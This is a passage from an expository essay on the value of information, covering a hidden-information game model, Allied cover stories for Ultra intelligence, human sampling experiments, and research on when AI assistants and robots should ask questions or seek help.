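He should never put off a correct guess that would keep her suspicion at or below c, because making it now gets him the payoff sooner at no extra risk. He therefore faces a choice only when one more correct guess would make her leave. He can make that guess and finish, or miss on purpose until her suspicion is low enough that a correct guess won't drive her away.

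Wang solves the case where c = 1/(m + 1) and m is a whole number. When her suspicion is exactly at the threshold, m misses make room for one safe correct guess, which he can follow with one that makes her leave. Waiting is better than finishing now if

dᵐ + dᵐ⁺¹ > 1

If waiting is worthwhile once, it is worthwhile every time, so a patient player never lets her leave.

For example, suppose she leaves if her suspicion exceeds 1/4, so m is 3. Suppose also that a is 1 and b is 8, so her suspicion starts at 1/9.

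| Discount factor d | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 0.62 | Guess correctly twice, after which she leaves |
| 0.62 to 0.82 | Guess correctly, miss once, then guess correctly twice, after which she leaves |
| Above 0.82 | Guess correctly, miss once, guess correctly, then repeat three misses and a correct guess for ever |

The middle plan exists because her suspicion is still slightly below the threshold after his first correct guess, so the first wait takes one miss instead of three. A moderately patient player will therefore wait only once. Even the most patient player ends up right only one time in four, although he always knows the answer. Waiting is less attractive against a more suspicious opponent because reassuring her takes more misses. If she leaves when her suspicion exceeds 1/10 instead of 1/4, d must be above 0.93 for him to keep her playing.

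Wang acknowledges that the model's opponent is too mechanical. Someone who saw three misses and a hit, over and over, would realise that this was not guesswork. The model also makes every correct guess equally valuable. If the stakes varied, the informed player would sometimes miss on purpose even when a correct guess was safe, to save the correct guess for a bigger prize. In a two-round game by Lee (2023), which Wang cites, an informed player uses his knowledge at once if the first prize is large and pretends to be uninformed if it is small.

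### Cover stories for Enigma

The best-known real case is from the Second World War, when codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read messages German forces had enciphered on Enigma machines. The Allies called this intelligence Ultra. Oehlen (2025) describes in *Enigma* how Bletchley sent decrypted U-boat messages to the Operational Intelligence Centre in London, where naval staff decided how to respond. The Admiralty ordered the staff never to endanger the source with an operation that might arouse suspicion. Wang begins with the film *The Imitation Game*. In the film, however, the mathematician Alan Turing stops his colleagues from saving a convoy and later promises a statistical system for choosing which attacks to prevent.

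Written rules explain how commanders were supposed to use such intelligence safely. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a declassified report for the American board in charge of communications intelligence, lists five methods:

- send reconnaissance before attacking a specific target
- attribute the information to another source, such as a prisoner or a real or invented agent
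- use a lower-grade decrypt that could account for the same knowledge
- put conclusions into general intelligence documents without indicating where they came from
- leave exact times, places and targets out of orders that the enemy might capture

*The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993) describes how the British used reconnaissance to hide their codebreaking in the Mediterranean. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley and became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Before the British attacked a supply ship, an aircraft or submarine had to sight it and send a signal that the enemy could intercept. The crew didn't know why their commanders had sent them there. The sighting made an attack based on a decrypt look like any other. Hinsley says the Germans and Italians concluded that the British had 400 submarines, when they had 25, and a huge reconnaissance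 force on Malta, when they had three aircraft.

Hammond reports in *Air Power and the British Anti-Shipping Campaign in the Mediterranean, 1940-1944* that Malta received seven Maryland reconnaissance aircraft in 1941 and soon had 23, although losses and transfers then cut the number by almost half. The figure of three aircraft therefore can't be right for the whole campaign. Even in daylight, strike aircraft without radar or other technical aids found their targets only a third of the time, so they often needed a scout to guide them. Using reconnaissance as cover therefore took little extra effort, because the British had good reason to fly many of these missions anyway.

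Letters from the time confirm that commanders took the rule seriously. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2011) quotes an exchange from November 1941, after a signal from Malta gave details of an enemy convoy. Winston Churchill asked the head of the Secret Intelligence Service whether the signal had endangered the source. The reply was that it came from an aircraft sighting, which naturally matched the decrypts. The same month, Churchill told the commander in the desert to pass on such information only on his own authority and with "not too close a coincidence."

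Relying on cover stories could limit the use of intelligence. According to *Enigma cipher machine*, from Teaching History with 100 Objects, commanders couldn't act on it if nobody could supply a cover story in time. A false source may also be less convincing than the real one. Early in the war, officials attributed decrypts to an invented agent, whom Churchill continued to call Boniface. Ralph Bennett, who had worked on the decrypts, argued that generals distrusted agents and so paid little attention to this material. Hinsley, reviewing Bennett's book in the London Review of Books in 1989, replied that almost everyone who received Ultra after the first campaigns knew what it was. He thought a shortage of German army decrypts did more to limit Ultra's value in North Africa before 1942.

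### What the Allies held back

In the Atlantic, the Allies at first used Ultra mainly to steer convoys away from U-boats. Reconnaissance couldn't explain why a growing number of U-boats were finding fewer convoys. According to Hinsley, the British let captured submariners write home about an amazing radar that could detect submerged U-boats from hundreds of miles away, and told their own pilots to spread the same story if the Germans interrogated them. The Germans held an enquiry, decided that Enigma was safe and blamed the radar.

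Oehlen used 43,272 decrypts of U-boat messages, from December 1942 to the end of the war, to test whether the Allies held back. The study compares U-boats whose position the Allies had just read with others on patrol. In the days after a decrypted position report, a U-boat's success against merchant ships fell by about 80%, probably because convoys changed course. But its chance of surviving the next five days fell by only 1.1 percentage points, so the Allies sank about one extra U-boat for every 90 reports.

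Oehlen attributes part of this difference to restraint. A convoy might miss a U-boat for many reasons, but the German command knew exactly how many U-boats it had lost and roughly where. So saving ships was safer for the Allies than sinking U-boats. The decrypts also led to more U-boat sinkings late in the war, when the Allies had less to lose if the secret came out. The extra losses fell mainly on the most successful commanders.

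This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Sinkings may have increased later more because the Allies got better at sinking U-boats than because they changed their policy. U-boats were hard to sink even when the Allies knew where they were, and Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, gives much of the credit for the victory of 1943 to long-range air cover, better radar and aircraft carriers.

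Oehlen estimates that the decrypts saved 421 merchant ships, or 40% of the losses the Allies would otherwise have suffered. Sinking U-boats from the start as effectively as in 1944 and 1945 would have saved about 80 more. That figure probably overstates how many ships the Allies lost through restraint, since they lacked some of the necessary equipment earlier. It also leaves out what they would have lost if the Germans had changed their codes in response.

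### The Coventry story

The documents do not support the most famous story of restraint in using intelligence, that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry on 14 November 1940, killing 507 civilians, to protect the Enigma secret. *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry* (McIver, 1981) traces the story's popularity to books by William Stevenson, Anthony Cave Brown and F. W. Winterbotham.

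Decrypted messages showed that the Germans were planning a major raid called Moonlight Sonata, but Gilbert (2008) finds that the messages did not identify its target. The intelligence summary of 12 November suggested London and the surrounding area. On the day of the raid, Churchill was leaving for the country when he received a new report. He turned back, expecting London to be the target, and spent much of the evening on the Air Ministry roof waiting for the bombers.

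Some clues pointed to Coventry. The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940* reproduces an Air Staff note about a prisoner who named Coventry and Birmingham as targets. A decrypt of 12 November also mentioned a raid on Coventry, according to the International Churchill Society (2009), but analysts had no evidence connecting it to Moonlight Sonata. Gilbert's statement that the decrypts gave no clue to the target is therefore a little too strong. Even so, the evidence suggests a mistaken forecast rather than a deliberate sacrifice.

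The British also did not hold back to protect the source. At three in the morning on 14 November, the Air Staff ordered a counter-plan that included jamming the German radio beams, attacking the bombers' airfields and sending up as many night fighters as possible. Once the beams showed that the target was Coventry, fighters patrolled over the city and fire engines came from the surrounding towns.

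### An opponent who already suspects

In Aumann and Maschler's model, the opponent knows from the start that the other player is informed. In Wang's, the opponent has doubts but only watches and never tests them. The Germans had suspicions and several chances to act on them. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007) recounts that in August 1943 an agent inside the US Navy warned them that the Americans were reading Enigma messages, but they did little about it. Their experts were so confident in the machine that they looked for other explanations.

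The Allies were also unusually well placed to judge how suspicious the Germans were. Gilbert describes decrypts from March 1943 in which the Germans wondered about the quality of British intelligence. Wang's informed player always knows how close his opponent is to her threshold, but most people with a secret source have to guess.

A more alert opponent could send a false message and see who reacted to it. She may even benefit from being spied on. Wang cites a model by Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano (2014) in which an established company knows that a possible competitor is spying on it and can distort what the competitor sees. If both know how accurate the spying is, the established company benefits from being spied on, and benefits more when the spying is more accurate.

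The opponent may also have secrets. Until the end of 1942, the Germans were reading a British naval cipher used for convoys. When each player knows something the other doesn't, Aumann and Maschler's theorem no longer gives a single value for the long game. In one of Renault's examples, one player can guarantee himself an average payoff of only −1/4, but the other can't be sure of keeping him below 0.

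### Information that goes stale

An opponent can also cut off a source without suspecting anything. Wang gives the example of universities that make everyone change their passwords every year. In February 1942, the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a more complex Enigma, and Bletchley couldn't read their messages until December. Someone who saves a secret for later risks losing the source this way. If the source has a 10% chance of disappearing each round, a discount factor of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the example with a threshold of 1/4, this is just enough to make him use up his advantage early instead of waiting forever.

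Information from the source also loses value with time. Hinsley thought an Enigma decrypt was useless if it came a week late. Oehlen found evidence that even hours mattered. The Germans changed the Enigma settings daily but reused some on even dates. In 1944 and 1945, this let the codebreakers finish about eight hours sooner on those days. U-boats hit 23% fewer Allied ships on even dates.

In Aumann and Maschler's model, the state never changes, so the informed player can wait as long as he likes before using what he knows. If chance picked a new game before every round and told only him, his past moves would reveal nothing about the current game. He could then use his knowledge in every round and earn 1/2 each time. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) describes a theorem by Renault for the cases in between, where the state changes gradually.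 The long game still has a value, given by a formula much like Aumann and Maschler's.

U-boat positions changed similarly, so the Allies would have lost little by revealing that they had known where a particular U-boat was the week before. They used cover stories to hide that they could probably read its next message too, a secret that stayed valuable for years.

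## How well people and AI agents judge when to look

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how closely people follow rules like these. They usually offer participants observations at a known price, calculate how many are worth buying, and compare that with the number participants buy. Researchers have recently begun similar tests on AI systems that can act immediately, ask the user a question or consult another model.

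### Watching or betting

In 1966, Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards published an experiment in which one of two lights came on in each of 1,000 rounds. One light came on more often, either 60% or 70% of the time. In each round, a participant could bet on a light or watch without betting. A correct bet won 5 cents and a wrong one lost 5 cents. Participants saw which light came on only if they watched, so they had to give up a bet to see it.

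This is close to Wald's problem. Suppose someone knows that one of two lights comes on 70% of the time, but not which one. Betting on that light earns 2 cents a round on average, and betting on the other loses 2 cents. The best plan is to watch until one light leads by eight, which takes about 20 rounds on average, and then bet on it every time. *Efficient visual information sampling develops late in childhood* (Jones, Landin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the participants watched eight or nine times as much as they should have. They also spread their watching over the whole game, and many bet on each light about as often as they had seen it come on.

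The way they bet may have cost them more than the extra watching. In the example, someone who watched nine times too much would miss about 160 bets, worth $3.20 of a possible $20 or so. Someone who bet on the more common light only 70% of the time would win 58% of their bets, instead of the 70% they would win by always betting on it, and their average winnings per bet would fall from 2 cents to 0.8 cents.

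One explanation for the extra watching, described in *Active information sampling in health and disease*, is that new evidence changes people's beliefs less than it should under Bayes' rule, so they need more of it to feel sure. Another is that people suspect the lights might change. Navarro and Newell (2014) tested the second explanation in *Information versus reward in a changing world*. Each of their 108 participants played five games of 50 rounds, and each game favoured one light by 70 to 30. The bias never changed for one group, but for the other it reversed during four of the five games. The second group watched less in the first ten rounds and more later, as it should have, but both groups behaved as if changes were more common than they were.

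To measure how much such a mistake lowers a player's score, Navarro and Newell ran simulated players on one stable and one changing sequence. A correct bet scored 1 and a wrong one −1.

| | Player assumes no change | Player assumes a 5% chance of change each round |
|---|---|---|
| The lights don't change | 29 | 21 |
| The lights change | −11 | 15 |

A player who expects change in a stable game loses 8 points, while one who expects stability in a changing game loses 26. Continuing to check therefore gives a higher expected score if the player thinks the chance of a changing game is above about 24%. The scores come from single sequences, so the exact threshold means little, but the difference between the two mistakes is large.

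### Buying clues to a hidden target

Other experiments charge for each observation. Juni, Gureckis and Maloney (2016), in *Information sampling behavior with explicit sampling costs*, asked people to touch a hidden circle on a screen. Players could buy dots scattered at random around its centre, and each dot made the circle easier to find but reduced the prize. Players bought about 1.5 dots too many in one condition and showed no significant bias in the other.

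Jones and colleagues turned this into a fishing game for children and adults. A fish was worth 20 points, less one for each dot, and a miss scored nothing. The researchers also measured how accurately each player could find the middle of a group of dots, to calculate the best number of dots for that player. The table shows the averages.

| Age | Reliable dots: bought | Reliable dots: best | Unreliable dots: bought | Unreliable dots: best |
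|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| 8–9 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 10–11 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 13–15 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Adults | 4.7 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

The youngest children bought too few dots, especially when the dots were unreliable and the children needed more. On average, adults bought close to the best number, although 23 of the 29 differed significantly from their own best number.

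Buying slightly too many or too few dots lowers a player's average score very little in this game. A player who found the exact middle of the unreliable dots would do best with eight, averaging 6.96 points. Seven dots would average 6.91, nine 6.85, and five 6.27, about 90% of the maximum. Scores therefore give players only weak feedback, and they have little chance to discover small errors in how many dots they buy.

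Whether people buy too much or too little information often depends on its price. In *Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment*, healthy participants bought too many samples when they were expensive and too few when they were cheap. People who felt that their memory or thinking was getting worse bought more at both prices, so they bought the right number when samples were cheap but overspent even more than healthy participants when samples were expensive. *The role of the human hippocampus in decision-making under uncertainty* also reports that both healthy people and patients with a brain disease bought too many samples at high prices. In both studies, people bought fewer samples when the price rose, but still too many.

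### Stopping after a few free samples

When samples are free, people often take surprisingly few. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two options. Half of the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The others learned about them by clicking two buttons, each of which produced a random payoff from one option. They could click as often as they liked before making a choice that counted, and the median student in this group clicked 15 times.

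With so few clicks, students easily missed rare outcomes. In one problem, they chose between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points. Of the 25 students who learned about it by clicking, 18 never saw the 32. Only 20% of the 25 chose the gamble, compared with 48% of those who had read the odds. Across all six problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

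*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, later combined data from many such experiments. Across 40,246 choices, people took a median of 20 samples, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome.

It is less clear that these people sampled too little. In the problem above, the gamble averaged 3.2 points, against 3 for the certain option, and each point was worth 2 cents. Choosing correctly therefore earned only 0.4 cents more on average, and no other problem offered a larger gain. The students didn't know this in advance, but they could have learned from a few clicks that the stakes were small. Wulff and colleagues point out that the best number of samples depends on how burdensome people find sampling, how much they value a correct choice, and what payoffs they expect.

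Evidence is stronger that people stop too soon when they see items one at a time and can't go back to one they have rejected. Psychologists can calculate the best stopping rule for such tasks, and Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people chose an item too early.

### Avoiding answers and paying for useless ones

People sometimes decline useful information even when it is free and takes no effort. In an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007), participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About 74% chose the equal split. In another version, there was a 50% chance that the stranger's two payoffs were swapped, so taking $6 might also be the generous choice. Participants could find out by clicking a button, but 44% didn't.

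Anyone who wanted to help the stranger needed that information. But someone who learned that the $6 option was the selfish one would have to give up a dollar or feel mean. As with the spoiled novel, the information affects how much the person enjoys the outcome, so Good's theorem doesn't apply directly. Unusual attitudes to risk, such as risk-weighted preferences, can also make people avoid evidence, but they aren't needed to explain this refusal.

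People also pay for answers that can't help them decide. *Paying For Confidence* discusses an experiment by Tversky and Eldar Shafir about students deciding whether to go on holiday before they know an exam result. Many wanted to wait for the result, although they would go either way, as a reward for passing or a consolation for failing. They may have thought their choice depended on the result because their reason for going did, or they may have just wanted to know why they were going.

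### Assistants that can ask first

A computer program told to book a flight to London doesn't know the traveller's budget or preferred departure time. It can ask, but every question takes up the traveller's time. In *Value of Information* (January 2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues tested several ways to decide whether to ask or act, using the language models GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The models had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point, diagnose one of 15 diseases for 10 points, predict which of three flights a traveller would prefer, and buy a product from a vague description. Each question a model asked reduced its score by a fixed amount, which the researchers varied.

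Their method makes the model carry out the calculation that the prospector used for his survey:

1. The model gives a probability for each thing the user might want.
2. It drafts several questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how that answer would change its probabilities.
4. From these figures, it works out the net value of each question.
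5. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero.

The researchers compared this calculation with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide whether it was sure enough to stop asking, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The calculation matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. In the guessing games, when each question took 0.01 points off the score, the calculation scored 23% more than the best confidence threshold.

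A confidence threshold does worse partly because, as in the tiger problem, it doesn't account for the stakes. Suppose the model gives two candidates a 50% chance each, and one question would show which is right. The answer is worth 0.5 points if the candidates are animals and 5 if they are diseases. If each question deducts 1 point, the model should ask only about the diseases, but a threshold would treat both cases the same.

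The calculation covers only one question at a time, so it has the same weakness as the myopic rules in earlier sections. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a guess is right 1% of the time. One yes-or-no question raises that to 2%, a gain of 0.01 points, which the 0.01-point deduction for asking cancels out. A model that strictly followed the rule would therefore guess at once, even though seven good questions would identify the animal for certain, for a net score of 0.93. The models did well in practice, perhaps because their stated probabilities were less even. Dong and colleagues compared the methods with one another and not with the best possible plan, so the models may still have fallen well short of it.

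Other researchers have trained models to ask for clarification when they need it. Dong and colleagues note that this training usually requires a simulation designed for each task, whereas their method works without further training. But their method depends on the model's stated probabilities being reasonable. If a model gives a wrong guess about what the user wants a probability near 100%, it won't ask.

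*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, a similar system for answering ambiguous questions. It drafts five possible clarifying questions, estimates the value of the best one, and asks it only if that value is higher than the value of answering at once. The same language model drafts the questions, writes the answers and simulates the user's replies. If the model is wrong about what users tend to mean, it will misjudge both its answer and the value of asking for clarification.

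People face the same choice in conversation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models it with expected regret, which is the same as the value of perfect information. It is how much worse people expect to do by acting now than if they knew what the other person meant.

### Consulting several models

An AI system can also consult other models before it commits to an answer. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. The models differ in price, delay and accuracy, and a model may be better at recognising one answer than the other. The system queries one model at a time, updates its estimate after each response, and stops when its chance of error is low enough.

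Li and colleagues prove that when the required error rate is very low, a system using only two models can do nearly as well as the best possible plan, which may need every available model. The system picks one specialist model for each of the two answers, then consults the specialist for whichever answer the evidence currently favours.

Suppose one model recognises 95% of fraudulent payments but also flags 40% of honest ones, while a second recognises only 60% of fraudulent payments but flags just 5% of honest ones. The second is better to consult when fraud seems likely, because it seldom raises a false alarm. By the approximate formula for Wald's test, confirming a fraud with an error of 0.1% takes about 6 queries to the second model or about 10 to the first. Confirming that a payment is honest takes about 6 queries to the first model or about 10 to the second. If fraudulent and honest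 payments are equally common, a system that uses only one of the models needs about 8 queries on average, and one that switches between them needs about 6.

Li and colleagues also compare this sequential plan with one that fixes the number of queries in advance. When each answer contains only a little information, the best fixed plan costs four times as much as the best sequential one. In numerical experiments with 18 language models on a public benchmark, the benefits of the sequential plan were still substantial at practical levels of accuracy.

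The theory assumes that each model's accuracy is known and that every answer is independent evidence. But a model that misreads a question may well misread it the second time, and models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes. The system would then be too confident, because it would count a repeated mistake as further evidence.

### When a robot should call for help

Some robots combine a small, fast controller with a larger, slower model that can correct it. *When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, October 2026) gives a general rule that the controller should call the model when the expected improvement is greater than the cost of the call. The expected improvement is the chance that the controller is failing, multiplied by how much the model could help in that case.

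If failures begin at a constant rate, nothing gives warning of them, and each lasts until the next call, the robot should call at regular intervals of

√(2 × cost of a call / (cost of failure × failure rate))

The pursuer who paid to see the evader had a rule of the same form.

A robot can do better than a regular schedule only if its risk of failure varies and it can tell when the risk is high. In a simulation that allowed a call in a quarter of the steps, a robot that estimated the benefit of each call succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the alternative. Better timing made the difference, as it did for the trained pursuers. The advantage disappeared when failure was equally likely at every step. In other simulated tasks, Zhang measured how quickly the slow model's advice went out of date and used this to set a regular schedule. The schedule's cost was within 2.4% of the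 best possible.

Tests that use the full record of a run can overestimate how well a robot can foresee its failures. Zhang analysed 929 recorded runs of a system called RoboICL to see whether the timing of its calls predicted failure. A predictor given the whole record of each run ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 93% of the time. This fell to 62%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance, when the predictor had only the information available before the failure.

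Good timing also matters more when a call takes more time or computation. In a system called FiS-VLA, a call takes 52 milliseconds, about as long as one ordinary action, and the robot makes one every four steps, so calling more selectively would save little. In RoboICL, a call uses about a thousand times the resources of an ordinary action, so avoiding unnecessary calls matters far more.

Zhang also tested the account on simulated robot arms, with OpenVLA-7B as the fast controller and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the slow model. The robot called for help when the rule required it, but the help lowered its success rate. The fast controller completed 58% of the tasks on its own and 43% when the slow model could rewrite its instructions. In a second set of tasks, the loss was 42 percentage points. When the robot could undo rewrites that hadn't worked, it did exactly as well on the second set as it did without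 help. Information should not harm an agent that can ignore it, but this robot had no way to ignore bad advice until it could undo the rewrites.

### What counts as a mistake

To judge whether someone looked too much or too little, a researcher has to know what looking cost that person and what the result was worth. The cost may include effort as well as any stated charge. In *Boosting Serotonin Increases Information Gathering by Reducing Subjective Cognitive Costs*, people turned over cards to judge which of two colours was more common among 25 cards. In one condition they could turn over as many as they liked for free, so someone who cared only about points would have continued until the answer was certain. A drug that raised serotonin made people gather more information, apparently because the effort bothered them less.

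Jones and colleagues tested whether boredom was a hidden cost that led six- and seven-year-olds to buy too few dots. They let 11 other children of that age have the dots for free. These children took 18.5 of the 20 available dots on average, and took as many at the end as at the start. Boredom is therefore unlikely to explain why the first group bought so few.

A hidden cost can explain why people buy too few samples when samples are cheap, but not why the same people buy too many when they are expensive. Adding a hidden benefit can explain both. *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling* had 104 adults draw beads from a jar to work out which of two colours was more common in it. A correct answer earned 10 points, and each bead cost 0, 0.1 or 0.4 points. Suppose that 60% of the beads are the more common colour and that a player can draw as many as she likes.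 Suppose also that each bead takes effort worth 0.15 points to her, and that being right gives her satisfaction worth another 10 points. The table shows how many beads she should draw on average.

| Price of a bead | If only points matter | With effort and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

A participant who wants something besides points may do best by buying fewer of the cheap beads and more of the expensive ones than would maximize her points. People seem to differ in what they want from such tasks. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* found that some participants gathered a lot of information to be accurate, while others preferred to decide quickly and accepted more errors.

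However, a researcher who can freely choose the hidden costs and benefits can justify almost any behaviour. These costs and benefits explain a behaviour only if there is separate evidence for them, as there would have been if the children had also ignored free dots. Some choices can be recognised as mistakes without such evidence. For example, a participant who bets on the less common light three times in ten wins less money without saving any effort or learning anything.

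The designer of an AI assistant sets the penalty for asking a question, and may set it wrong. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question, but a user who doesn't mind one question may be annoyed by the fifth. Suppose the right penalty is 1 point for the first question, 2 for the second, and so on. An assistant that perfectly follows instructions to use a constant penalty of 2 will be too reluctant to ask the first question and too willing to ask the third.
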